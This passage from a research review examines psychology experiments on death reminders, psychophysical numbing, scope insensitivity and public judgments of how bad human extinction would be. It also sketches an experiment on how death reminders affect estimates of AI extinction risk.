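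Across the whole sample, the death group's estimates were 364 years higher, but the difference was not significant (p = .31). With about 136 people per group, the study had about an 86% chance of detecting an overall effect of d = 0.37, the size that Chen and colleagues recommend planning for. The interaction with patriotism sought in the first study was not significant either (p = .25), but the three-way interaction between the reminder, patriotism and afterlife belief was (p = .03). The table gives the reminder's estimated effect, in years, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

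| | Weak afterlife belief | Strong afterlife belief |
|---|---|---|
| Weak American identity | −577 | +380 |
| Strong American identity | +1,966 | −313 |

Only the increase of 1,966 years was significant (p = .04), and its confidence interval was 106 to 3,827 years. Scott predicted this pattern, but results this close to the significance threshold may not replicate. Even if the true three-way interaction were exactly as large as the one he found, a repeat with the same number of people would reach significance only about 59% of the time.

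A more serious problem is the order of the questions. Scott put the afterlife questions at the end, because asking them earlier would have reminded the dental-pain group of death. By then the death reminder had already changed the answers, lowering afterlife belief among strongly patriotic people and raising it among the less patriotic. Suppose a patriotic woman would have scored 5 on the nine-point afterlife scale after writing about dental pain, but scores 4 after writing about death, which moves her closer to the weak believers. If people like her already expected America to last a long time, the average estimate among weak believers will rise even though nobody has changed their mind about America. Random assignment therefore cannot make the weak believers in the two groups comparable. Scott acknowledges the problem and recommends repeating the study with the afterlife questions asked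 in advance.

He also uses afterlife belief to explain the first study. He had excluded highly religious students because another project at the university needed them, so most of his participants probably had no strong hopes of heaven. He thinks this is why the split analysis found an effect without taking religion into account. But this explanation also makes the failure of the planned regression harder to explain, because the predicted effect should have been most likely to appear in a patriotic, mostly irreligious sample.

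*Long live A(me)rica!* (Scott, Schimel and Sharp, 2021) reports a longer series of six studies, and Dolan (2021), in *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife*, gives more of its history. In the first study, of 90 Canadian students, those who identified strongly with their nation added 2,382 years to their estimates after a death reminder. A replication with 116 more students found no such effect. This failure led the researchers to explore their data and then to add afterlife belief to the later studies, which had 1,012 American participants in total. The abstract cites both Canadian studies as evidence that only people without afterlife beliefs raise their estimates. The second study appears to support that claim only when the analysis takes afterlife belief into account, a condition the researchers added after the replication failed.

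The American studies are better evidence because the researchers knew by then what they were looking for. Scott and colleagues report that general religiosity could not explain the pattern and that a different measure of the nation's expected survival gave a similar result. In the last study, patriotic people without afterlife beliefs had less death anxiety if they expected the country to last longer. That is a correlation, and a cheerful temperament could produce both the lower anxiety and the longer expectation. All of the work comes from one team, and replications by others in this field, such as those of Treger and colleagues, have often failed. An independent team would need to measure afterlife belief first and find the same three-way pattern before the result deserved much confidence.

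Suppose the effect is real. To see what it would do to a risk estimate, assume that a nation has the same small chance of ending every year. If it is expected to last L years on average, its chance of ending within a century is

1 − e^(−100/L)

This gives 3.1% for 3,187 years and 1.5% for 6,520 years. Even the largest difference in the thesis, found among 29 patriotic students, therefore only halves the risk. The overall difference of 364 years in the American study would lower it by about an eighth. A bias of either size would matter to a government setting a budget, but it would explain only a small part of a hundredfold disagreement.

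Patriotism was more clearly related to expected survival than the death reminder was. Each additional point on the seven-point American identity scale went with about 700 more years of expected survival (p < .0001). Attachment to a group seems to make people expect it to last longer, although confidence in a country's future may instead make people more attached to it. A country can also end without its people dying. If Canada joined a larger federation, for example, a Canadian who mourned the loss of the country might still expect to have great-grandchildren.

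### An article predicting the end of humanity

In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues had participants read a scientific article predicting the end of humanity and indicate how far they accepted the prediction. The researchers expected belief in an immortal soul to make the prediction easier to accept, because people who don't believe in a soul can live on only through other people, which would be impossible if humanity ended.

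The first two studies compared people who firmly believed in a soul with people who did not. According to Levesque's (2016) report on the psychology news site PsyPost, participants had answered questions about religion weeks earlier, so the article could not have affected their answers. Firm believers resisted the article less in both studies. The second study, with 81 people, added an unrelated scientific article. Believers and non-believers accepted it about equally, so believers were not simply more willing to agree with anything scientific.

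These two studies cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Many religions teach that the world will end, so people who have heard this since childhood may find a scientific version plausible even if believing they have a soul gives them no comfort. The other three studies are less open to this problem because they changed what people were thinking about.

In Study 3 (80 participants), some people first answered a questionnaire that turned their thoughts to symbolic immortality, such as the mark they might leave on the world. Firm believers in a soul who answered it agreed less with the article than firm believers who did not. Study 5 (74 participants) repeated this but moved the predicted catastrophe to between 50 and 200 years in the future, a range chosen so that participants' friends, children and even grandchildren would be safe. Believers and non-believers still differed, and the questionnaire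 still had an effect, so worry about particular relatives is unlikely to explain the results.

In Study 4, 144 participants were split into three groups that thought about symbolic immortality, their own death or severe dental pain. Among firm soul believers, the symbolic immortality group accepted the article less than either of the other groups. Neither Levesque nor the abstract by Lifshin and colleagues reports how the death group compared with the dental pain group, which is the comparison that tests whether a death reminder makes people resist news of extinction. The reported results are equally compatible with the death reminder having no effect, so the study is not evidence that it causes such resistance.

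The studies do support a motive connected with legacy. People who have just thought about the mark they will leave become less willing to accept that nobody will be around to see it. This fits the immortality hypothesis, and it might apply to an engineer who hopes to be remembered for building AI. But a plainer explanation is that thinking about one's legacy means picturing future people, and a future that is easy to picture seems more likely. A questionnaire about life in 2200 that never mentioned the participant could separate the two explanations. The samples were also small. If half of the 80 people in Study 3 were firm believers and half of those answered the questionnaire, the main comparison was between groups of about 20.

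Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, used extinction as part of the reminder. The researchers varied whether participants had been thinking about their own death and whether they watched an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video. Thoughts of death came to mind most easily in people who had both a death reminder and the apocalyptic video, yet this combination reduced worldview defence. The researchers argue that a culture with no future offers no symbolic immortality, so people have less reason to defend it.

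This result counts against the expectation of Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction warnings make people defend their worldview and reject the message. Rihs and colleagues note that extinction threatens a culture, which should increase worldview defence as a death reminder would, but also makes the culture look short-lived, which should reduce it. Because the theory allows both results, neither supports it much. Large replications of the essay experiment also found almost no worldview defence after an ordinary death reminder, so there may have been little for the video to reduce.

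### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers reminded people of death and then asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction. ORI's *The End of the World*, a research project on public views of human extinction that began in May 2025, describes the scientific literature on that wider subject as "scanty".

The experiment would not be difficult to run. To avoid the problem in Scott's second study, participants would complete a survey a few weeks beforehand about their belief in an afterlife, attachment to humanity and opinions about technology. In the main session, they would write about either death or dental pain. Half of each group would then answer the outcome questions immediately, to detect conscious denial. The other half would complete a mood questionnaire first, to allow time for the slower defences the theory describes.

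The first outcome question would ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It would define extinction as the death of every human being, because some people who talk about the end of the world mean only the collapse of civilisation, as the social psychologist Matthew Billet told DW. In separate questions, participants would then rate how bad extinction would be and choose whether to give part of their payment to a group working to prevent it. They would also estimate the chance of another event, such as people landing on Mars by 2100, to help show whether the reminder had just made them give lower numbers in general.

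The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. A reasonable choice is a fall of one fifth, such as from 5% to 4%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes this century is 5%. Percentages this low bunch together near zero, so log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are better for comparing them. A fall from 5% to 4% moves the log-odds from −2.94 to −3.18, a shift of 0.23. A fall from 2% to 1.6% produces almost the same shift, so the effect to detect would change little if people gave a lower figure for AI alone.

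Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 on this scale, which would put roughly two-thirds of them between 0.7% and 28%. The effect is then d = 0.23/2 ≈ 0.12. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. That comes to about 1,150 per group, or 4,600 for the four groups. A pilot study should replace the assumed standard deviation with a measured one, and the researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat answers of 0%, which have no log-odds. Testing whether the reminder affects believers and non-believers differently would take far more people. Comparing the effects in two halves of a sample requires about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same size, or roughly 18,000 here.

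Two difficulties would remain even with that many participants. First, a question about human extinction is itself a reminder of death, so the dental-pain group would also have death somewhat in mind when answering. Asking for the probability before any other question about extinction would limit this. Second, the experiment only measures the effect of a few minutes' writing. Someone who has long avoided the thought of death might give the same low estimate in either group, so the comparison would not detect their denial.

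Researchers could study lasting fear of death by comparing people who differ in it, although such comparisons cannot establish causes. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a related survey, in which people lower in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. This points away from denial, because anxious people who coped with the danger by denying it might be expected to have the more favourable views. However, neuroticism is much broader than fear of death, and an anxious person may worry about AI for the same reasons they worry about everything else.

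## Do lives count for less when more are at risk? The refugee camp experiment and its replications

The claim about AI risk combines fear of death with the idea that very large numbers of deaths leave people unmoved. Psychologists have tested a weaker version of the second idea by asking people how much they value saving a fixed number of lives in a small or a large disaster.

### The value function

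Slovic's comparison with the brightness of lights has a simple mathematical form. If N people die and v(N) is how bad that seems, then

v(N) = N^b

where b is a number below 1. If b were exactly 1, every death would add the same amount. At b = 0.5, the function is a square root, so a thousand times as many deaths seem only √1,000 ≈ 32 times worse.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars. The judgments fitted a power function with an exponent of 0.32, at which a thousandfold rise in deaths seems about nine times as bad. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues add that a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as great, but that fits an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 0.32 would make it seem about twice as great. When participants saw the same losses as deaths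 per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost no numbing.

If the function is curved, the value of a rescue depends on how many other people are in danger. Suppose 4,500 lives can be saved. In a camp where 11,000 people would otherwise die, the square root of the death toll falls from 104.9 to 80.6, a gain of 24.3. In a camp where 250,000 would die, it falls from 500 to 495.5, a gain of 4.5. The same rescue seems more than five times as valuable in the small camp. This effect is called psychophysical numbing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues consider it a mistake because in most circumstances "a life is a life" however many others remain in danger.

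### The camps in Zaire

They tested the idea in the summer of 1994, when more than a million refugees from Rwanda had fled to neighbouring Zaire and many were dying of cholera. In Study 1, 54 economics students imagined they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between four programmes of similar cost. Two were domestic, one to repair roads and one to create jobs. The other two would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000.

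At this stage, the students compared each camp with each domestic programme, rather than comparing the two camps directly. They used a scale from −6 (strong preference for the domestic programme) to +6 (strong preference for the camp). The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. The difference was statistically significant, but only about two-thirds of a point on a 13-point scale.

At the end, the researchers asked directly whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp. Nearly all the students had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number. Even so, 44% preferred the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger.

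Preferring the small camp could be sensible, because a little water might start a riot in a huge, desperate camp, or the people it saved there might soon catch cholera again. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of them used it to argue for helping the larger camp.

Study 2 gave 162 students a more detailed version. A small country could send a plane with a water-purification system, which would keep about 1,500 victims alive each day whichever camp it went to. The students rated the benefit in eight scenarios, one to a page, from 0 to 8. Their ratings averaged 6.46 when the plane went to a small camp and 4.54 when it went to a large one. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time.

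Only 60% of the students correctly said that the plane would save about the same number of people in either kind of camp. The researchers excluded the 17% who thought it would save substantially more in the small camps, since those students had a good reason to prefer the small camps. They kept the 23% who made the opposite mistake, which should have reduced the effect.

The students also paid little attention to probability. In half of the scenarios, the purification system had only a 60% chance of working, which cut the expected number of lives saved by two-fifths but lowered the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size, which should have made no difference, changed the ratings more than five times as much.

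### A curve or a percentage?

Study 2 also varied how much clean water a camp already had, which makes it possible to check whether the students were responding to the number of people in danger, as the value function predicts, or to the percentage that the plane would help. Each page gave the camp's population and the percentage of its clean water need that was met before and after the plane arrived. The plane met an extra 45% of the need in the small camps and an extra 2% in the large ones. If both percentages represent 1,500 people, the small camps had about 3,300 victims and the large ones 75,000. The table takes the square root of the number still without water.

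| Camp | Victims without water, before and after | Share of victims helped | Gain at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, little earlier aid | 3,167 → 1,667 | 45% | 15.4 |
| Small, much earlier aid | 1,667 → 167 | 45% | 27.9 |
| Large, little earlier aid | 71,250 → 69,750 | 2% | 2.8 |
| Large, much earlier aid | 5,250 → 3,750 | 2% | 11.2 |

According to the value function, the plane should seem about four times as valuable in a large camp that already has most of its water as in a large camp that has almost none. It should also seem nearly as valuable in the well-supplied large camp as in a small camp with little earlier aid, because similar numbers of people are still in danger. The students' ratings didn't fit these predictions. Earlier aid raised ratings by about half a point, while a large camp lowered them by about two points, and by the same amount at both stages of the crisis. The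 students seem to have responded mainly to the share of the camp the plane would help, which was 45% in the small camp and 2% in the large one.

The medical-funding study is open to a similar reading. In it, 165 students imagined running a charity that could give $10 million to an institution with a new treatment. They saw three diseases on separate pages, which had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year. For each disease, they stated the minimum number of lives the treatment would have to save to deserve the money. For 65% of the students, the minimum rose with the size of the disease. Their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000.

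For the largest disease, these students wanted at least one life saved for every $100 spent. Another 28% of the students gave the same minimum for all three diseases, and their median was 100 lives, or $100,000 per life. The gap suggests that few of the students had any idea what a charity should pay to save a life. With no price to go by, a student might reasonably start from the stated death toll and ask for a decent fraction of it. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues themselves think that many students chose a percentage for the smallest disease and then lowered it a little for the others, which is a form of anchoring that doesn't require any loss of feeling.

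The same students then ranked three treatments that the researchers described side by side. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people at risk, a second 15,000 of 160,000, and a third 20,000 of 290,000. Now 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved and only 16% by the proportion.

### The replications

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated both camp studies, running Study 1 three times and Study 2 twice. They recruited a total of 4,799 participants online in the United States and Britain.

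Study 2 replicated both times. The effect of camp size was large in all three experiments, with a partial eta squared of 0.55 in the original and 0.62 and 0.24 in the replications. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that camp size explains after setting aside the other influences in the design.

Study 1 did not replicate. In all three attempts, participants preferred to save the 4,500 refugees in the larger camp. The original effect was 0.14, and the three reversed effects were 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, with intervals that excluded zero. Ziano and colleagues call this reversal psychophysical sensitization. It would require b above 1 in the value function, so that each life seems to matter more when more people are in danger.

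They discuss several possible causes, including how participants compare the options, their political ideology, their knowledge of the crisis, and a tendency to put their own country first. That tendency could explain why participants favoured roads or jobs over refugees. It less obviously explains why they would prefer one foreign camp to another, since it would count equally against both.

The two studies may have had different results because only Study 2 gave participants the percentages. It printed them on every page and mentioned the 1,500 lives only in the introduction. Participants in Study 1 saw a fixed number of lives and the population of a camp, so they had to work out that 4,500 is 41% of 11,000 but under 2% of 250,000. Those who skipped the division may have noticed only that a camp of 250,000 sounded like the bigger emergency. The students who worried about contagion in 1994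 also had a reasonable argument for sensitization, since stopping cholera in a crowded camp protects more people who have not yet caught it. Neither explanation depends much on how strongly people feel, and adding percentages to Study 1 could test the first.

### One child with a face

If large numbers deaden feeling, people should feel most for a single person with a name and a face. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to such a person than to victims described only by statistics.

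In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. People who read about the girl donated $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics donated $1.17.

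Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The researchers wanted to see whether it would increase giving to the larger group or reduce giving to the girl. Among those who read the lesson, donations for the girl fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual but cannot create sympathy for victims described by statistics.

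They also asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and how far they thought they had a duty to help. The answers did not differ significantly between people who read about the girl and people who read the statistics, although the donations did. The researchers point instead to a stronger correlation between feelings and donations among people who read about the girl without the lesson (r = .55) than in the other three groups (.33 to .39). With about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size would often arise by chance.

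The girl also differs from the statistics because someone who helps her has helped one victim out of one, or 100%. Jenni and Loewenstein tested several explanations of the identifiable victim effect and found that the proportion of victims helped was the most important. Small and colleagues accept that proportions contribute, but they cite other experiments in which identifiability mattered by itself. In one, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the letter said that the charity had already selected the family than when it said that the charity would do so, although neither letter identified the family.

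Later research has found little or no effect. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016 and found an average of only r = .05 (d = 0.1). In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed those results with a correction for publication bias, which reduced the average to r = .002. The Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 15 to 1. One of the experiments had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of .004. Maier and colleagues also ran a modified version of the Save the Children experiment and did not find the effect.

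Another team repeated a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who had found that a name and picture increased donations for one sick child but not for a group of eight. The new version had 2,003 American participants, or 1,835 after exclusions. Each participant read that either one child or eight children would die unless someone raised $500,000 for a new drug, and some also saw names, ages and pictures. Participants then imagined they had earned $5 and said how much of it they would give.

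Neither the number of children, the pictures, nor the combination of the two made a significant difference to donations. The money was imaginary, which may have made it too easy to be generous. Average offers were around $3, and in one condition more than a third of participants offered the full $5, so those participants could not show whether they would have given more to someone else.

This result is a problem for the idea that compassion fades as the number of victims grows. Participants reported the same distress and sympathy for eight children as for one. They also did not offer more money, although the same $500,000 would save eight lives instead of one. Their responses showed scope insensitivity but no sign of numbing.

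### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence of a flat response is the study of birds in oil ponds that Yudkowsky described. It arose from a legal dispute over the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Exxon faced claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists estimate such losses by contingent valuation, which means asking the public what they would pay to prevent them. Exxon paid a group of economists to examine whether the answers could be trusted.

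Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The questionnaire described migrating waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil, and a proposal for companies to cover the ponds with wire nets, which would raise prices. Each participant saw one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save each year.

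| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

If offers grew with the square root of the number of birds, an offer of $80 for 2,000 birds would rise to $800 for 200,000. It actually rose to $88, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.02. Individual offers varied widely, so given sampling error the true rise could be somewhat steeper, but nowhere near $800. Most people seem to have ignored the number of birds, which is a much stronger effect than psychophysical numbing.

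William Desvousges had expected the survey to pass what he considered a simple test. In a companion experiment with 1,607 people, participants also offered no more for a programme to reduce the harm from all oil spills than for one that covered only small spills. Exxon's economists concluded that such surveys were not accurate enough to decide what a polluter should pay. An expert panel appointed by the US government took the bird study seriously and in 1993 recommended that future surveys show that answers rise with the size of the damage.

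Exxon's interest in the result is a reason for caution, though the team says the company did not choose the topics or influence the work. A better objection is that the question was too hard, since few shoppers in Atlanta know how many ducks fly over the central United States or whether 20,000 is a lot to lose. About 17% of participants gave no figure, and the researchers excluded about another 12%, mostly people who rejected the idea of paying, along with a few who named enormous sums.

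Among participants whose offers remained, those who agreed that the death of any waterfowl is a serious problem offered roughly $40 to $60 more, after the researchers controlled for age, hunting and how much participants had read about the subject. This suggests that participants were answering a simpler question, such as how much they care about ducks or whether companies should cover oil ponds. Someone can answer such a question sincerely and give the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

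Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. If participants substituted an easier question, then $80 does not measure what 2,000 birds are worth to them. The survey is still good evidence that people who see a single unfamiliar number may ignore it. Changing the question did not reliably solve the problem. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Kevin Boyle, one of the original team, says that finding a response to scale in these surveys "remains a difficult task". Answers to the oil-spill survey became stranger when people were asked to say yes or no to a stated price. 34% agreed to pay $1,000, but only 3% named that much when they chose their own figure.

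### Seeing one number or both

Boyle also argues that the judgment in the bird study was harder than the ones people make in a shop. A customer who sees a small tin next to a large one can tell which is the better buy, but each participant in Atlanta was asked about only one number of birds. Psychologists call this separate evaluation, as opposed to joint evaluation, in which the same person considers the options together.

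The two methods often give different results because some quantities are hard to judge alone. Small and colleagues explain that a number of lives has no natural scale, so it is hard to say whether saving 4,500 is good or very good. A percentage has a scale from 0 to 100, and anyone can see that 2% is near the bottom. In separate evaluation, a percentage will therefore influence people more than a number of lives will. When two numbers of lives are shown together, even a person with no idea what either is worth can see that 20,000 is more than 10,000.

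Rating scales make the problem worse. A person who sees only a flood that kills 200 may call it "extremely bad", and another who sees only a war that kills two million may use the same words. Researchers who compared the average ratings of two such groups would find scope insensitivity, even if everyone in both groups would say without hesitation that the war was far worse.

Joint evaluation is also flawed, because it shows participants what the experiment is about. Someone who has just offered $80 for 2,000 birds and then reads about 200,000 may raise the offer merely to look consistent. A higher second offer would then show that people accept, on reflection, that numbers should count, but not that the number would have influenced them if they had seen it alone, as people usually do in the news.

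Comparison does not always help, either. The students in Study 2 rated all eight scenarios and still showed some of the strongest numbing on record. Comparison did seem to help in the medical-funding study, but the researchers also started stating how many lives each treatment would save. The effect may depend more on which figures people compare than on comparison itself. People who see 45% next to 2% will choose by percentage, while most who see 20,000 lives next to 10,000 will choose the option that saves more lives.

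### Neglect without proof of numbness

People neglect the size of a disaster, sometimes almost completely, but no single value function describes this neglect. The function's exponent was about 0.02 for birds in oil ponds, 0.32 for deaths per war and 0.99 for deaths per day, and it must have been above 1 for the online participants who favoured the larger camp. If the neglect came from a fixed weakness in human feeling, the exponent should not vary this much with the wording. People neglect size most reliably when they see one unfamiliar number by itself, or when a percentage draws their attention away from it.

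Reduced feeling remains a possible cause, but the experiments give it little support. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did not measure feelings, and in a footnote they distinguish their finding, which they consider "more cognitive or perceptual", from the emotional numbness Lifton described in Hiroshima. Small and colleagues measured feelings and found no significant difference. In the large study of sick children, feelings stayed level as the number of victims rose from one to eight. To show that numbness is responsible, researchers would have to raise the number of victims while keeping the proportion constant, show that people feel less for each victim, and show that restoring the feeling restores the response.

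These experiments measured how bad people think an outcome would be and what they would do or pay to prevent it; none asked how likely a disaster was. The results suggest two opposite predictions about human extinction. If each further death adds less to how bad a disaster seems, the last billion deaths should add the least. But if people respond mainly to proportions, extinction should seem exceptionally bad, because it is the only disaster that kills 100% of humanity.

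## How bad people judge human extinction to be

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. The second war is worse than the first, and the first is worse than peace. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

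Parfit's reason was that if some people survived, nearly all of civilised history could still lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He added that people with very different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret all the happy lives that never began. People who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret the loss of future achievements.

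### Five versions of the question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers classified people who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

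The main experiment had 1,251 British participants, who each saw one of five versions. The basic version gave only the death tolls. In another, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In a third, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. A fourth added to the basic version an instruction to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. In the last, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died.

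Schubert and colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the first and last with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They recruited this last group through groups concerned with such risks and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The table gives the share of each sample who found extinction uniquely bad.

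| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who prioritise existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out people who did not rank extinction worst. They were about a sixth of the British participants in the basic version and a third of the Oxford students. Including them barely changes the pattern. Among all British participants, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rises from 19% in the basic version to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

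Parfit was therefore right about most people's first answer. But people still thought extinction mattered. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, 78% called it bad, and respondents rated the need to prevent it 6 out of 7 on average.

### Do people fail to feel the last step?

If each additional death affects people less as the toll rises, the deaths of the last 20% of humanity should add little to how bad extinction seems. With a square-root value function for lives, the first 80% of deaths account for 89% of the total badness and the last 20% for 11%. Psychic numbing therefore predicts the majority's answer in the basic version.

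So does the absence of numbing. A person who feels every death in full will also choose the first step, because it contains four times as many deaths as the last one. For the last step to be greater, the first 80% of deaths would have to account for less than half of the total badness:

0.8^b < 0.5, which requires b > 3.1

With an exponent of 3.1, doubling the deaths would make a disaster seem more than eight times as bad. Anyone who considers only the deaths and has a lower exponent will choose the first step, so the basic version cannot detect numbing.

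The other versions are more useful because they keep the proportions at 80% and 100% but change something else. With a fixed exponent, the size of the last step relative to the first depends only on those proportions, so it should be the same for people and zebras, with or without a reminder about the future. But the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled when the question was about zebras, and also when it included the reminder.

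The zebra result is especially hard to explain by numbing. Most people presumably feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead human, yet they were more likely to think that losing the last zebras was the greater step. Schubert and colleagues conclude that strong feeling for human victims keeps people's attention on the immediate deaths. They inferred this from the pattern of answers, not from ratings of emotion. Another possible explanation is that people are used to thinking of wild animals as species to be conserved. The sterility version avoids this problem because its victims are human, but it gave a clear result only in Britain. The American increase, from 19% to 29%, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059).

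The reminder is the best test of whether people had overlooked the future. It added only a few sentences about what could happen afterwards, with no victims, names or pictures, and the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in both countries. People who were unable to feel the loss should not have changed their answers so easily. However, the basic version did not mention recovery. A participant who assumed that the surviving 20% would starve, or die out within a century, had a sensible reason to see little difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying. The reminder may have produced some of the increase by correcting that assumption.

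### Bias or considered value?

Writing for the British Psychological Society, Warren (2019) interpreted the results in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* as evidence of cognitive biases that more careful reflection might overcome. Schubert and colleagues suggest more cautiously that the answers may not be people's well-considered views. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) described the majority's judgment as not particularly stable.

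Their evidence that reflection changes minds is thin. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But people who are good at such puzzles may also differ from others in ways that explain the result, such as education. People who prioritise existential risk have probably thought about extinction more than anyone else in the study, and 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version chose the last step. That result is also inconclusive, because people who already agreed with Parfit are more likely to take up the cause.

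Some philosophers who have long thought about extinction still reject part of Parfit's argument. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that the fact that many people with good lives would never be born does not make causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) replied to them in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. The underlying intuition is older, and Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Someone who accepts this, and sees no other value in the survival of the species, can choose the first step without any failure of thought or feeling.

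On the strict view that merely possible people count for nothing, it makes no difference how happy they would be. Yet when participants were promised a very good future, only 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans still chose the first step. The strict view is therefore unlikely to explain most of the answers to the basic version.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, objected in a brief comment that this version was "a bit like leading the witness". The complaint is fair because the text describes a paradise and then says that extinction would destroy it. Some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The text also says that all human knowledge and culture would be lost, so participants could change their answers because they value music or mathematics, while remaining neutral about future people. The Unjournal also suggested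 that the answers to the basic version may just show that the public does not share the utilitarian aim of maximising total happiness.

Caviola and colleagues tested neutrality more directly. They asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant the world would be equally good, the average answer was 5.06. In a second study, the average answers were 5.64 for adding such a person to an empty world and 4.74 for a world of ten billion. Participants also thought that adding an extremely unhappy person was about as bad as adding an extremely happy one was good.

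These people were not neutral, at least when they considered one blissful life by itself. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the result and expects people's views to depend on which populations they are choosing between. Schubert and colleagues got a weaker answer to a vaguer question. When they asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average was 4.45, not far above the midpoint of 4.

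People may also value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between two histories with the same total number of people and the same happiness. In one, a million people are alive at a time for 300,000 years, and in the other, a billion are alive at a time for 300 years. People preferred the longer history, although someone who only adds up happy lives would have no preference.

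If each version of Schubert's question moves people in only one direction, the British public falls into four roughly equal groups. About a quarter find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, another quarter do once they are reminded of the future, and a further quarter do once they are told it will be wonderful. The rest do not in any version. Neglect of the future is a good explanation only for the people who respond to the reminder. Those who change their answer only when told the future will be wonderful may doubt that the real future will be so good, a factual judgment that may be correct. In the American survey, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (r = .51).

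### Extinction among other public goals

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Americans said on average that reducing extinction risk deserved funding more than areas such as education and health care did. But in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, when Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans in March 2024 to rank eight specific goals by importance, preventing extinction came only sixth. It ranked behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

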